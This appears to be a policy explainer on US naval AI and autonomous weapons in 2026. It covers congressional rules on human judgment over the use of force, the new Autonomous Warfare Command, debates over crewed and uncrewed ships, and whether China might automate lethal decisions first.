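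Much of the text came from a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and a good deal from one by Mark Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, report that the measure would effectively override the president's rewrite. This is true of the parts it would put into law, because the Pentagon could no longer drop them by itself. But the draft does not explain how much judgment is appropriate, so the Pentagon would still be mostly free to decide how much to require.

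The rules on records and incidents may be the most valuable for ships. On USS Gettysburg, the crew repeatedly reset their identification equipment without telling the group's commanders. A central record of near misses might reveal such a fault before anyone fires, if crews report honestly. The rule on supervision is harder to apply at sea, because nobody can supervise a missile flying through jamming or a vessel that has lost its link. Lawmakers would have to decide whether supervision up to launch is enough.

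The draft's testing rules also depend on staff at the Pentagon's office for operational testing, whose budget the administration proposed to cut by two-thirds.

The House armed services committee took up a different problem in its own version of the bill, which it approved on 4 June, the day before the memorandum, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* explains that this version would extend the directive to AI that helps to plan operations, develop targets, match weapons to them or recommend an attack. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change". He said that the Pentagon had used a lot of such software to plan strikes in the war with Iran, and that the software's reasoning was almost impossible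 to follow.

The House proposal addresses a weakness in the 2023 directive, which covers only weapon systems and so did not apply to the chatbot whose false report nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship. But a rule on anything that "materially" influences the use of force could also cover much ordinary staff work. Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former Air Force chief information officer, favoured oversight but worried that Congress would be slow to loosen the limits as the software improved.

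### Where things stood in December 2026

The 90 days ran out on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version. The secretary of defense has to tell the defence committees about any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, but need not tell the public, so Congress could learn of a new version first.

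On 30 September Hegseth announced a new headquarters under a four-star officer, the Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) describes its purpose as fixing a purchasing system that cannot keep pace with technology. According to a 30 November memo obtained by Vincent (2026) and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working by 1 October.

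Congress must approve any new combatant command, and the Senate committee's draft would permit one. According to the memo, if Congress does not act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems, and it does not cover who decides to fire them. The command could still affect captains, because if a central headquarters chooses the software and trains the operators, a destroyer's captain may control a missile vessel whose behaviour somebody else has set. The Patriot accidents of 2003 show the risk of giving crews rules that they did not write.

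The defence bill was close to passing but had not become law. The full House had approved its version by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). On 8 December the House Armed Services Committee released a final text of 4,110 pages. According to Smith (2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*), the Senate wanted to combine the bill with other legislation, including a measure to fund the government after that Friday, while the House was moving it separately.

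The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a section on "operational autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels". Neither the Senate committee's rules on human judgment nor the House's rules on planning software are binding until both chambers pass the same bill and the president signs it.

### Four views of the human role

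Sam Tangredi, a retired Navy captain who teaches at the US Naval War College, argues that uncrewed systems will have to make lethal decisions without direct human input in wartime, according to Defense Daily's *Navy AI Expert*. His example is the Triton, a surveillance drone that people control from the United States. They may lose that control in a war with a country that can attack the communications link.

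John Babick starts from the same problem but reaches a different conclusion in *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027*, which considers what a ship's executive officer needs from software. He argues that it must run on the ship's own computers rather than in the cloud, because a destroyer may have no network in a fight. It must also have clear limits and show the reasons for its advice. Babick would use it to spot patterns in maintenance records, summarise logs, and find the right procedure when a compartment is flooding. He wants it to free tired sailors for decisions that need human judgment, not to replace that judgment.

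The two men disagree less than they seem to, because they have different craft in mind. A drone that loses its link is cut off from the person who controls it, whereas a destroyer still has its captain aboard, who can decide alone, as captains did before radio. Tangredi's argument therefore supports more autonomy for uncrewed vessels but gives little reason to take decisions away from officers on crewed ships.

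Babick's standard is also a useful test for software that advises on targets. A watch officer can't check "hostile, 90 per cent", but if the software gives a reason, such as "hostile, because there was no reply to the electronic challenge", the officer can ask whether the equipment is working, which would have been worth asking on USS Gettysburg.

Deveraux, another contributor to the debate, would define human judgment across the whole engagement, not only at the moment of firing. This definition fits Aegis well, because people make most of the important choices when they write and activate doctrine statements, before any missile appears. It would also make sense of the directive's vague wording, because a reviewer could ask what each person knew and decided at each stage.

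The board that drafts a rule and the captain who activates it may each rely on the other to exercise the real judgment. A definition of this kind would work better if it named one officer responsible for the whole sequence, as responsibility of command already does on a crewed ship.

In Britain, Al Carns, who became armed forces minister in 2025, reportedly spoke in June 2026 of preparing to remove the human. Preparing for this is easier to justify than doing it, because a navy can build and test a fully automatic mode, and learn how often it makes mistakes, while keeping it switched off in operations. But once the mode exists, a commander under attack will be tempted to use it, so the navy needs to test it before an emergency.

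### Would China delegate first?

American officials have suggested that the United States may have to develop autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any policy has to account for what adversaries are doing. At sea, the main rival is China, whose choice on autonomous weapons is hard to predict because of how its navy commands ships.

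On a Chinese warship, the captain shares authority with a political commissar, an officer who represents the Communist Party. The two normally have equal standing, and the ship's party committee decides important matters. In an emergency, the captain can generally act first and explain later.

This arrangement could push the Chinese navy towards automation. Two officers who have to agree usually take longer than one, and they have no time to consult each other about a missile nine seconds away. Leaders who worry about their officers' loyalty might also prefer software, which cannot defect or refuse an order.

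It could just as well make the navy cautious. The party keeps commissars on ships to keep political control over the use of force, and software that might start a war by mistake would weaken that control. A party that does not let a captain command alone seems unlikely to give a program more freedom than the captain has. But it may accept software that carries out rules written by the leadership, which would move decisions from the ship to headquarters.

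China's public statements do not settle the matter. In 2018 its diplomats supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but they defined these so narrowly that a weapon a person could switch off would not count, so the ban would affect very little that any navy owns. Outsiders also know far less about how Chinese crews set their weapons than about how American crews set theirs, so confident predictions in either direction deserve some scepticism.

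Another problem with the claim that rivals will delegate first is that the US Navy adopted automatic fire and the CAPTOR mine during the Cold War. If China built faster missiles, American captains would have a stronger reason to use automatic defences, but the 2023 directive already exempts those from senior review. Rewriting the directive would matter more for weapons that search for ships to attack. If China delegated decisions to such weapons, the United States would face pressure to do the same, but American missiles would be no better at telling warships from the merchant ships around Taiwan.
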